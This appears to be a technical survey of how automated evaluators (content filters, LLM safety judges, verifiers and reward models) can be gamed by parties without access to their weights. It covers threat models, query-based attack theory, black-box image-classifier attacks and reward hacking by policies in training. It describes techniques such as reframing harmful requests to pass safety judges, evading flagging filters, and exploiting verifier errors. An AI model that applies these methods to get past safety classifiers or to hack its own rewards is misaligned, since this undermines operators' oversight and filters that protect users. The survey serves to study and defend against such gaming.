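# Gaming automated evaluators without access to their weights: threat models and evidence

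## Who games an evaluator, and what they can see

An automated evaluator is a system that judges an input and gives a verdict that someone acts on. The input may be a chat message, a scientific paper or computer code, and the verdict may be a yes or no, a score, or a written review. Operators use these systems because they cost little and work at a scale that human reviewers cannot match. They also make mistakes, and anyone who benefits from a favourable verdict has a reason to look for those mistakes. Evaluator gaming means obtaining a favourable verdict that the input does not deserve, given the evaluator's purpose.

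*SoK* (2023), a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues of 164 attacks on image classifiers, notes that most early studies of how to fool machine-learning models assumed an attacker who could read the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Such an attacker can compute which small change to an input would most affect the model's verdict. Most parties with a motive to game an evaluator cannot see its weights. They submit inputs and observe the outputs, or they practise on another model. A model in training receives only the evaluator's rewards.

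### Four kinds of evaluator

A content classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, usually kinds of harm. The documentation page for OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a typical one. A developer sends text or an image and gets back an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the page's example, a still from a war film is flagged and scores 0.86 for violence. Developers use these results to filter messages, send doubtful ones to a human reviewer, or act against the accounts that submit them.

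An LLM judge is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to grade, compare or approve outputs. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies selected from 863, describes it as a function R = P(X, C). X is the set of samples under judgment, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples), and R is the result: a score, a ranking, a choice of the best candidates, or a written rationale. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence used a system of the last type in 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar a paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer, but 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed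 their view of a paper.

The remaining two kinds, verifiers and reward models, are used mainly in training. In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received higher rewards. A verifier is a rule, program or model that marks an answer right or wrong, often by comparing it with a reference answer. A reward model is a model whose score serves as the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model with both. For mathematics, a rule compared the number the policy put in a marked box with the known answer. For programming, a compiler ran the policy's code against a set of test cases. Helpfulness has no answer key, so the company trained a reward model for it on 66,000 pairs of responses.

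The four names describe how an evaluator is used as much as how it is built. For example, an LLM judge becomes a reward model when someone trains another model on its scores.

### What counts as gaming

Let A(x) = 1 if the evaluator accepts input x, and T(x) = 1 if x deserves acceptance. Gaming is then the search for an x with

A(x) = 1 and T(x) = 0.

The notation comes from *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a study of faulty verifiers. One of Ray's deliberately faulty checkers takes the first number in a response as the answer. Asked for 17 + 25, a model could write "42 is tempting, but the final answer is 43", and the checker would mark it correct. For a content filter, acceptance means letting the message through. For an evaluator that returns a score, A(x) = 1 when the score clears the operator's threshold.

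The false-positive rate is the share of undeserving inputs of a given kind that the evaluator accepts. (Moderation engineers often use the term the other way round, for harmless messages that a filter blocks.) The kind matters because an average over many kinds of error can look tolerable even when the evaluator accepts one kind every time, and a party searching for weaknesses needs only one. When Ray ran 60 incorrect answers through math-verify, an open-source checker, it accepted 10 of them (17%). All 10 were of one type, in which the right value appears in passing but the response never states it as a final answer, and the checker accepted every example of that type. Ray's count depends on requiring a final-answer marker, which is stricter than math-verify's own rule.

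As that caveat suggests, the definition is awkward because somebody has to supply T. Ray uses a stricter verifier as a stand-in but does not treat it as proof of correctness. In other settings, reasonable people disagree about T. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) got harmful requests past several safety judges by adding a sentence that asked, for a teaching slide, only why someone might make such a request. They concede that passing such a message is not necessarily a mistake.

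A looser definition, used for scores, compares an input with its own earlier version. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write f for the AI reviewer's score and V for the merit that a consensus of responsible experts would assign. An author looks for a rewording x′ of paper x such that f(x′) is much larger than f(x) while V(x′) ≈ V(x). The second condition reflects the idea that the science has not changed, but it does not establish that the new score is undeserved, since the AI reviewer may have underrated the original. They drew 80 of their 100 papers from conference rejections, which makes underrating less likely, though conferences do reject good papers.

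### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can observe and stands to lose, and what resources they have. Results about gaming an evaluator mean little without one, because an attack that works with a million attempts may be useless to someone who gets three.

An attacker usually wants a single undeserved acceptance, but can have other goals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates integrity violations, in which the attacker makes a model perform wrongly, from availability breakdowns and from privacy compromises, in which the attacker extracts information about the model or its data. Li, Huang and colleagues add that when a deployment sends low-confidence verdicts to a human, an attacker wants the judge to be confident as well as wrong, so that no one reviews the case.

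An attacker's knowledge of the target ranges from white-box to black-box. White-box access means seeing the target's weights and gradients, the derivatives that show how the output responds to small changes. NIST's broader definition also includes the training data and the model's design. Black-box access means submitting inputs and seeing outputs. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights.

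Black-box attackers can still know a lot. Li, Huang and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial safety judge from TypeSafe AI that answers a developer's preset questions with probabilities. They set out three levels of attacker knowledge, none of which includes the weights. At the lowest, the attacker sees only what happened to the message. At the middle level, which they treat as the realistic default, the attacker also knows the questions Jev answers, because TypeSafe AI publishes a recommended list in its public guide. At the highest, the attacker buys access to Jev and experiments in private before attacking the real target.

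Feedback is what the evaluator returns after each attempt. Suya and colleagues distinguish attackers who can query the target before the real attempt from those who cannot, such as a malware writer who has no access to the victim's scanner. For attackers who can query, the main divide is between label feedback, which gives only the verdict, and score feedback, which gives a number. Suppose a message scores 0.86 for violence and a rewording brings it to 0.81. Both versions may well be flagged, in which case only an attacker who sees scores learns that the rewording helped and can build on it. Many real interfaces fall between the two and return scores for only the few most likely categories.

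The same evaluator can give different feedback to different people. OpenAI's classifier returns scores to the developer who calls it, while a person using that developer's app may see only that a message did not post. That person could sign up as a developer to see the scores, but would still not see the app's own thresholds. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so scores collected this month may not reliably predict next month's.

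A query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can submit before money, time or detection ends the attempt. OpenAI's classifier is free but rate-limited, according to the company's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), so a million queries of a thousand tokens each would cost $42. Money hardly constrains attackers at these prices, and rate limits and the fear of detection matter more. Suya and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the attacker has an encrypted model on their own hardware and can query it without limit, though its parameters stay secret.

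The penalty for being caught varies more than anything else on the list. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for all violations of its terms, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Attempts to fool a filter are presumably a small part of that total. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is harsher towards individuals. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, text planted in a paper to manipulate a language model can lead to the rejection of every submission by the same author, whether or not all the co-authors knew.

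### Five parties without the weights

| Party | Goal | Knowledge | Feedback | Budget | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User facing a content filter | Get a forbidden message through | The published policy, sometimes the filter's exact questions | A label; scores if the user can call the same filter as a developer | Rate limits, small fees, patience | Loss of the account |
| Author facing an AI reviewer | A better review for the same science | Often the review form, seldom the reviewing model | None before submission; practice scores from a model of the author's choice | About $1 and five minutes per abstract | Rejection of all the author's papers for planted instructions; probably little for rewording |
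| Developer seeking leaderboard rank | A higher place than the model's answers merit | The type of judge, perhaps its name | A score or a preference | API fees and rate limits | Loss of rank and reputation |
| Competitor copying a model through its interface | A working copy, or some of the parameters | Public documentation | Whatever the interface returns: labels, scores or text | Fees and the volume that passes unnoticed | Loss of the account, perhaps a lawsuit |
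| Policy in training | None of its own; training favours whatever earns reward | None needed | A reward for every output | Millions of graded outputs, at the operator's expense | No ban; the operator may repair the evaluator or stop the run |

The real reviewer assesses the paper only once, so the author has to practice on a stand-in. In the procedure of Li, Zhang and colleagues, a language model proposes four new versions of the abstract, an AI reviewer rates each version six times, and the best version replaces the current abstract if it scores higher. Five rounds make 120 practice reviews. Their headline success rate of about 38% comes from runs that used the same model for the practice and final reviews, so it describes an author who has guessed the reviewing model correctly. They measured separately how well the abstracts carry over to other models.

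This author is also unlikely to be caught. ICML forbids specially crafted text that aims to manipulate language models, which, read literally, could cover an abstract tuned against an AI reviewer. But a violation would be hard to prove, because the tuned abstract looks like the result of ordinary scientific editing.

The leaderboard developer resembles the attacker in *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), who restyles an answer without changing its content and watches a black-box judge's score, within a budget set by API costs and rate limits. The paper names distorted leaderboards as one consequence of such attacks, but this is a threat model, not a real case. The penalties in the table for the developer and the competitor are inferences from ordinary commercial practice.

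The competitor attempts model extraction, which means trying to draw out information about a model. NIST classes this as a privacy compromise, and it is not gaming in the sense of A(x) = 1 and T(x) = 0. It matters here because anyone with a good enough copy of an evaluator can see the copy's weights and attack it in private.

### The policy as a special case

Nobody needs to suppose that a policy wants to cheat. Ray's account of the threat assumes no access to the verifier's source code and only repeated reward feedback, which is what ordinary training supplies. The training method in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how little else is required. For each question the policy writes 16 answers. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method computes an advantage

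Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 answers are wrong, but the verifier mistakenly accepts one, which earns 1 while the others earn 0. The accepted answer's advantage is about +3.9, and each of the others gets about −0.26. The formula doesn't account for whether the accepted answer is correct. A capable model might also reason about its grader, but the calculation is the same whether or not it does.

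If the verifier rejects all 16 answers to a question, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that question. So a policy can learn to exploit only those errors that it sometimes triggers by chance. Its propensity for a given kind of output is how often it produces that output before training on the reward begins. If its propensity for outputs that fool the verifier were zero, it would not learn to exploit even a badly broken one.

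The number of attempts made in training weakens that protection. Each training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained purely with rule-based rewards, used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 graded outputs. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million graded outputs. An output with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt would turn up about five times. A user of a content filter could not expect to keep an account after submitting 5.3 million attempts from it, but in training the operator poses the questions, pays for the computing and wants the attempts to continue. A failed attempt only makes the policy slightly less likely to repeat it.

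The operator does have one advantage over the owner of a public filter: it can inspect every output and reward, because they all pass through its own machines. DeepSeek-AI also limited which evaluators it exposed. It kept neural reward models out of the reasoning training because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward through the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task.

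### Relatives of the target

An attacker without the target's weights may still have those of a closely related model. Of the eight systems that Li, Huang and colleagues compared, five have weights that anyone can download: three general-purpose GLM models, and the safety classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. If an operator installs one of these unchanged, any attacker who guesses which one it is has white-box access. If the operator adapts it first, attackers can still use the public version as a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. An attack built on a surrogate and then used on the target is called a transfer attack. In the gray-box setting of *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026), for example, the attacker alters an image until a public model misjudges it, with a limit on how much any pixel may change, and then submits the image to a judge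 that the attacker has never seen.

A surrogate's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the target. Suya and colleagues sort attackers partly by how far their data overlaps with the target's training data, and they treat a public pretrained model as a way to get such overlap without holding any data. They caution that good public models, though plentiful for images, may be missing in other fields, particularly security-critical ones.

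A policy and its evaluator can also be closely related models. DeepSeek-AI gave its helpfulness reward model the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus a component that outputs a score. It trained the reward model on preferences from DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model as DeepSeek-R1. The policy has no access to the reward model's weights, but models this closely related may well share some blind spots.

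## What theory says can be learned from answers alone

An attacker who has no model related to the target has to learn from the target's answers. Research on how many answers that takes began with spam filters. Lowd and Meek (2005) objected in *Adversarial Learning* that earlier work on evading filters assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of them. Their attacker can submit any message but learns only whether the filter blocks it. Learning theorists call each such submission a membership query.

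### Finding a cheap input that passes

Lowd and Meek's spammer has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and the filter blocks it. Changing the message costs something, because a weaker pitch sells less. If xᴬ is the ideal message and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, the cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|.

The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and wants to find the lowest-cost message that passes, or one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest. Lowd and Meek count a type of filter as vulnerable if some procedure always finds such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (for example, as its square or cube).

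They proved that linear classifiers are vulnerable in this sense. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features are continuous quantities, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the passing message. At some point the verdict flips, so the feature changed last must carry weight. With n features this takes at most n queries.
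2. Adjust that feature until the message sits almost exactly on the boundary between the two verdicts, then move it a known distance away.
3. For every other feature, find how far it must move to flip the verdict. A feature with twice the weight needs half the distance, so the distances reveal the relative weights.
4. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

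The attack works because a linear classifier gives each feature the same weight in every message. The weights a spammer measures using a message not worth sending therefore also apply to the one the spammer most wants to send.

Each word in an email is either present or absent, so the spammer cannot adjust it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that in this case even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But the spammer doesn't need to know which words matter. Starting from a message that already passes the filter, the spammer undoes every unnecessary change, replaces any two changes with a single one if the message would still pass, and stops when neither step is possible. The resulting message has at most twice the minimum number of word changes.

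Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer did not know the filters' 290,000 features and guessed words from either a 23,000-word dictionary or a list of 1,000 words. The median attack changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list, and usually came within 17% of the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, and the worst case took 6.5 million. These figures exclude runs that could not start because no change to the body of the message flipped the verdict, which happened in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. Lowd and Meek designed the procedure to be easy to analyze and expected a spammer with some knowledge of the field to need far fewer queries.

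Even so, it would be hard to send 9,000 test emails to one account without anyone noticing, and the filter must stay the same while they are sent. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowing the current filter would help against one that is frequently retrained, but did not answer the question.

### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers whose blocked or passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal data and block everything outside it.

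When the blocked region is convex and cost is defined as in Lowd and Meek, the attacker can start by picking a cost limit C. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped body around the ideal input. With D features, this body has 2D corners, two per feature, and each corner changes only that feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the classifier blocks them all, convexity guarantees that it blocks every input within the limit, so the attacker raises C. If one corner passes, the attacker has a working input at cost C and tries a lower limit. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to D.

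Gaming an evaluator can take far fewer queries than copying it, because the attacker never has to learn the shape of the boundary. For convex regions in general, learning that shape would take exponentially many queries.

"Polynomial" can still mean hopeless, though. When the passing region is the convex one, the method of Nelson and colleagues needs on the order of D⁵ queries, or 10¹⁵ for a thousand features. The choice of cost matters as well. Suppose the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance and the blocked region is convex. Then any method that guarantees a cost within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum needs, in the worst case, at least

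[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D−2)/2)

queries. With 100 features that is about 1.3 million queries to get within a factor of two, and about 10³⁷ to get within 10%. A defender shouldn't take much comfort from this. The bound concerns an attacker who insists on a nearly minimal change, and many attackers would settle for any input that passes and still does its job.

Nelson and colleagues list several practical obstacles. Answers may be noisy or only partly visible, and the attacker may not know all the features. The attacker must also submit real emails, and it can be hard to write one with a prescribed set of feature values. Today's evaluators add another obstacle, because the accepted region of a large neural network need not be convex. Without convexity, the attack is no longer guaranteed to succeed, though it still might.

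*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, where the attacker's position depends on the number of queries. It gives a lower bound on the queries needed to match the best white-box attack. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly how unpredictable they are.

### The arithmetic of feedback

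Some of the query counts don't depend on convexity. To find a point on the evaluator's decision boundary, an attacker can start with one accepted input and one rejected input and query the point halfway between them. Whatever the answer, one half of the line still has an accepted end and a rejected end, so the attacker keeps that half and repeats. Each query halves the gap, so locating a boundary point to precision e, as a fraction of the original distance, takes about log₂(1/e) label queries, or 20 for one part in a million.

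Text has no halfway points in this sense, but an attacker can list the differences between two messages and use binary search to find how many to swap. A thousand differences take about 10 queries. The method assumes that the evaluator always gives the same answer to the same input. It also finds only some point on the boundary, which may be a garbled, useless message.

Copying the evaluator would take many more queries. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so identifying a linear classifier with 150,528 8-bit weights could take at least 1.2 million label queries.

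Scores allow a different approach, because they can show which way to move. To estimate how a score f responds to one input value xᵢ, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is the direction that changes only xᵢ. This method, called central differences, costs two queries per input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a single gradient costs 301,056 queries, and an attack normally takes many steps, each with a new gradient.

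Practical attacks therefore estimate the gradient in a few directions. The attacker picks a random direction that changes all the pixels a little and measures the slope along it with two queries. Fifty such directions take 100 queries. On average, they capture only about √(50/150,528), or 1.8%, of the gradient's length, so a small step along the estimated gradient improves the score about 1.8% as much as a step of the same size along the true gradient. But the estimate takes about one three-thousandth as many queries, so the attacker gets more improvement per query.

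All of this assumes that the score is smooth, meaning that small changes to the input produce small, visible changes in the output. If an interface rounds scores to two decimals, a slight change to one pixel will usually not change the reported score. Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because one word must be replaced with another. An LLM judge may also give the same text a different score each time, which is presumably why Li, Zhang and colleagues rated each version of an abstract six times. Averaging reduces this noise slowly, so detecting an improvement a tenth the size of the noise takes hundreds of repeated ratings.

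Attacks do seem to take fewer queries when each answer reveals more. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) attacked language models that were not acting as evaluators. They needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the text of the replies, and about a hundred when they also saw the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens.

An attacker with no useful feedback can still guess. If each independent attempt has probability p of being an exploit, the first success comes after 1/p attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% at n = 1/p and about 95% at n = 3/p. Guessing doesn't require smoothness or a convex region, but p must stay constant. If the operator fixes the relevant error partway through, the attacker has to start over.

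### When a failed query costs more than a successful one

The counts so far treat all queries alike. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that this is the wrong measure for security systems, which can throttle or suspend users whose inputs are flagged as bad. They found that existing label-based attacks made many flagged queries, which would probably make them ineffective against such a system. Their own versions of these attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some needed many more queries in total.

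An attacker can get fewer flagged queries by making more queries in total. If the line between a passing input and a flagged one is divided into 1,000 segments, binary search needs 10 queries to find a segment where the verdict changes, and perhaps half of those are flagged. An attacker limited to one flagged query has to test points in order from the passing side, which may take 999 queries. If two flagged queries are allowed, 45 queries in total are enough.

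Blind sampling is affected more because nearly every failed attempt is flagged. Suppose p is one in a thousand and the operator closes an account after ten flagged messages. Each account has about a 1% chance of success, so the attacker should expect to use up about a hundred accounts. The expected number of attempts, 1/p, is a suitable measure for a policy in training, because failed attempts don't get it banned.

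### Selection as search

An operator can also run a blind search against their own evaluator without meaning to. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question, an evaluator scores them, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one in a thousand of the model's answers exploits an error in the evaluator and outscores every honest answer. With n = 1,000, 63% of the answers the operator keeps will be exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this effect amplification, where an evaluator's error that is rare under the original model can become common after selection or training.

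Researchers often measure how far selection or training has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(y) is the original probability of output y and P(y) is the new one,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows as the new model favours outputs that the old one rarely produced. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

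log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Many papers treated this as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. In their simplest example a model has two equally likely outputs, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is much less than 1, a condition that long texts often meet.

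A limit of 5.9 nats on the divergence alone is looser than the restriction built into best-of-n, which can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. Within 5.9 nats, a model could produce only outputs that used to appear about once in 370 attempts, or it could spend a tenth of its answers on outputs that used to have a probability of about 10⁻²⁷. The divergence averages over everything the model writes, so a very large change adds little to it if only a small share of the answers is affected.

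### Errors with heavy tails

That loophole matters because developers use the KL divergence as a safeguard. When they train a policy on a reward model, they commonly maximize the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the policy's divergence from the original model. They hope that a policy close to the original will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when this hope is justified. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is an output's true quality and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how often X is extremely large. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

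The proof takes the outputs whose error exceeds some large t and raises their total probability to c/t. Each of these outputs has an error of at least t, so the average reward rises by about c or more, whatever t is. The table shows the calculation for c = 10, with one heavy tail and one light tail.

| Error threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost if the old probability was 1/t³ (heavy) | KL cost if it was e⁻ᵗ (light) |
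|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

If the evaluator's error is heavy-tailed, the attacker (or the training process) can get the same reward with less and less divergence from the original model by making the exploits rarer and more extreme. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed error, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is on average no better than the original model. If the error is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If that error is also independent of quality, loosening the penalty on divergence makes true quality rise without limit.

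The result proves that bad policies exist, but not that training would find one. The exploits in the second row of the table had an original probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so a policy would need about 10¹⁸ attempts to find one by chance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 5.3 million. To find one in that few attempts, a policy would have to progress through less extreme exploits, each earning more reward than the last. Kwa and colleagues also think ordinary training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to settle on one of these nearly unchanged policies.

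Two openly available reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. Their scores for 16,000 ordinary model-written texts roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02. Such a search cannot cover every possible string, but many evaluators rule out extreme errors because their scores have an upper limit, such as a verifier that returns 0 or 1 or a classifier whose scores stop at 1.

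The reassuring half of the theory also rests on a questionable assumption, that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails for real reward models, and they cite experiments in which true quality fell as training pushed the reward up. They also give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the evaluator makes errors, sometimes large ones, only on outputs with quality between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to outputs in that range whose scores were raised by error, and however strict the selection, average quality never rises much above 1.

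### Rewards that cannot be hacked

One might hope to avoid these problems with an evaluator that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such an evaluator can exist. They call the evaluator's reward the proxy and compare it with the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total that policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

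J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ would increase the proxy reward but decrease the true reward. If no two policies are related in this way, the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair.

Their example is a robot that cleans houses. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy but lower under the true reward.

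That holds only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If it can instead clean each room with some probability, it might raise the attic's probability from 50% to 60% and cut the kitchen's from 50% to 20%. The proxy then goes up by 0.1 and the true reward goes down by 0.2. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Whenever the available policies include a region in which every probability can shift a little in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. This is because both rewards are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and if two linear functions are not aligned, some shift raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, since these also contain such a region.

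For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy exists as long as the policies do not all lie on a single line when described by how often they take each action. The original proof overlooked this condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added. The result applies to an operator choosing among five finished models, but it does not establish whether the operator's evaluator is unhackable. Training a language model shifts a huge number of probabilities by small amounts, so it looks much more like the continuous case.

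An imperfect evaluator will not necessarily be hacked. The definition is very strict, arguably too strict by Skalse and colleagues' own account. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if the difference between them is tiny, both are terrible, or training would never reach either. The researchers noted in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. The theorem also concerns one fixed proxy. An operator who finds an exploit and repairs the evaluator has a new proxy, which is almost certainly hackable too, but perhaps only by policies that are harder to reach.

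*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what an operator would worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A reversal between two policies that are both better than the base no longer counts. An operator with a trustworthy measure of true reward can test for reward hacking under this definition by comparing the model before and after training.

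## Experiments that query classifiers

After the early work on spam filters, many experiments with query attacks used image classifiers. Images, unlike text, can be changed by tiny amounts. The usual target was a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. The attacker tried to alter a photograph slightly so that the network put it in the wrong category.

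### Scores and labels

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared attacks that used different kinds of feedback from the same network. For each photograph, they picked a wrong category at random and tried to make the network assign the photograph to it, without changing any pixel value by more than 5% of its range. The attack that uses the network's scores estimates the gradient by testing random changes to the image, moves the image a step towards the wrong category, and repeats.

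| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all categories | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top category and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top category only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The median attack with full scores used a total of about 2% of the 536,406 queries needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel on this network.

The attack in the last row receives no score, so it estimates one by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the network still chooses the wrong category. The network does so more often when the image is well inside that category's region than when it is near the edge. Each estimate takes dozens of queries, and the whole attack takes more than 200 times as many as the attack with full scores. Clarifai, a company that sold a detector of explicit images, charged from $2.40 per thousand queries after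 the first 2,500. At that rate, the median score attack would cost about $22 and the median label attack about $6,500, which is still a tolerable price.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for only some of its labels. They altered a photograph of a dog until it looked like one of skiers, while the service still labelled it a dog. They presented this as a demonstration and gave no success rate.

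*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduces the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted label. It starts with an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. The final changes were about as small as those from attacks that used the network's gradients, but the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million predictions per image on average. A standard gradient attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradients.

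Much of that effort went into making a small change even smaller. In one example, the attack turned a picture of a dalmatian into a picture of a cat while the network still classified it as a dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, a person would already have seen only a cat, so an attacker who wanted to get the picture past a filter could stop there.

Brendel and colleagues also tested two networks trained with a defence that makes gradients almost vanish. A simple gradient attack failed on both networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded. On one network, it needed only slightly larger changes to the input than it did without the defence. Hiding gradients therefore gives an operator little protection against attacks that don't use them.

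### When a flagged query may cost an account

Later label attacks cut the number of queries by one to three orders of magnitude. Because a total hides how many of the queries are flagged, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed to measure

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of being flagged.

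The researchers ran several existing attacks on an ImageNet network and counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the photograph's true category. At least half the queries were flagged in every attack. The Boundary Attack had 3,843 flagged queries out of 4,555, to reach a much looser target than in the original experiments. HopSkipJump, a more efficient successor, had 953 out of 1,752. A share of about half is natural because queries give the most information near the boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs, and if that boundary is roughly flat there, a random step lands on the flagged side half the time.

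Their remedy was to replace binary search with a walk from the passing side, so that each search for the boundary ends at its first flagged query. How well this works depends on how much of an attack consists of such searches:

- RayS, which limits the largest change to any pixel, spends most of its queries on them. The new version cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 and raised total queries by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4.
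- OPT spends nearly all its queries on them. Flagged queries fell by a factor of 7.3, but passing queries rose about 350-fold.
- HopSkipJump mostly makes single checks in random directions, which a walk cannot replace. The researchers had to substitute OPT's way of estimating gradients. Flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, and total queries rose by a factor of up to 1,400.

They thought the slower attacks, including the modified OPT and HopSkipJump, were probably impractical. But one version of RayS, with a coarser walk that also stopped early, made 1.8 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer passing ones, because the original attack had made unnecessary queries.

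They then attacked a commercial detector of explicit images, using 200 pictures. For changes of the same size, the original RayS typically needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged, while the new version needed 311, with 79 flagged. The changes were visible, but the pictures remained explicit.

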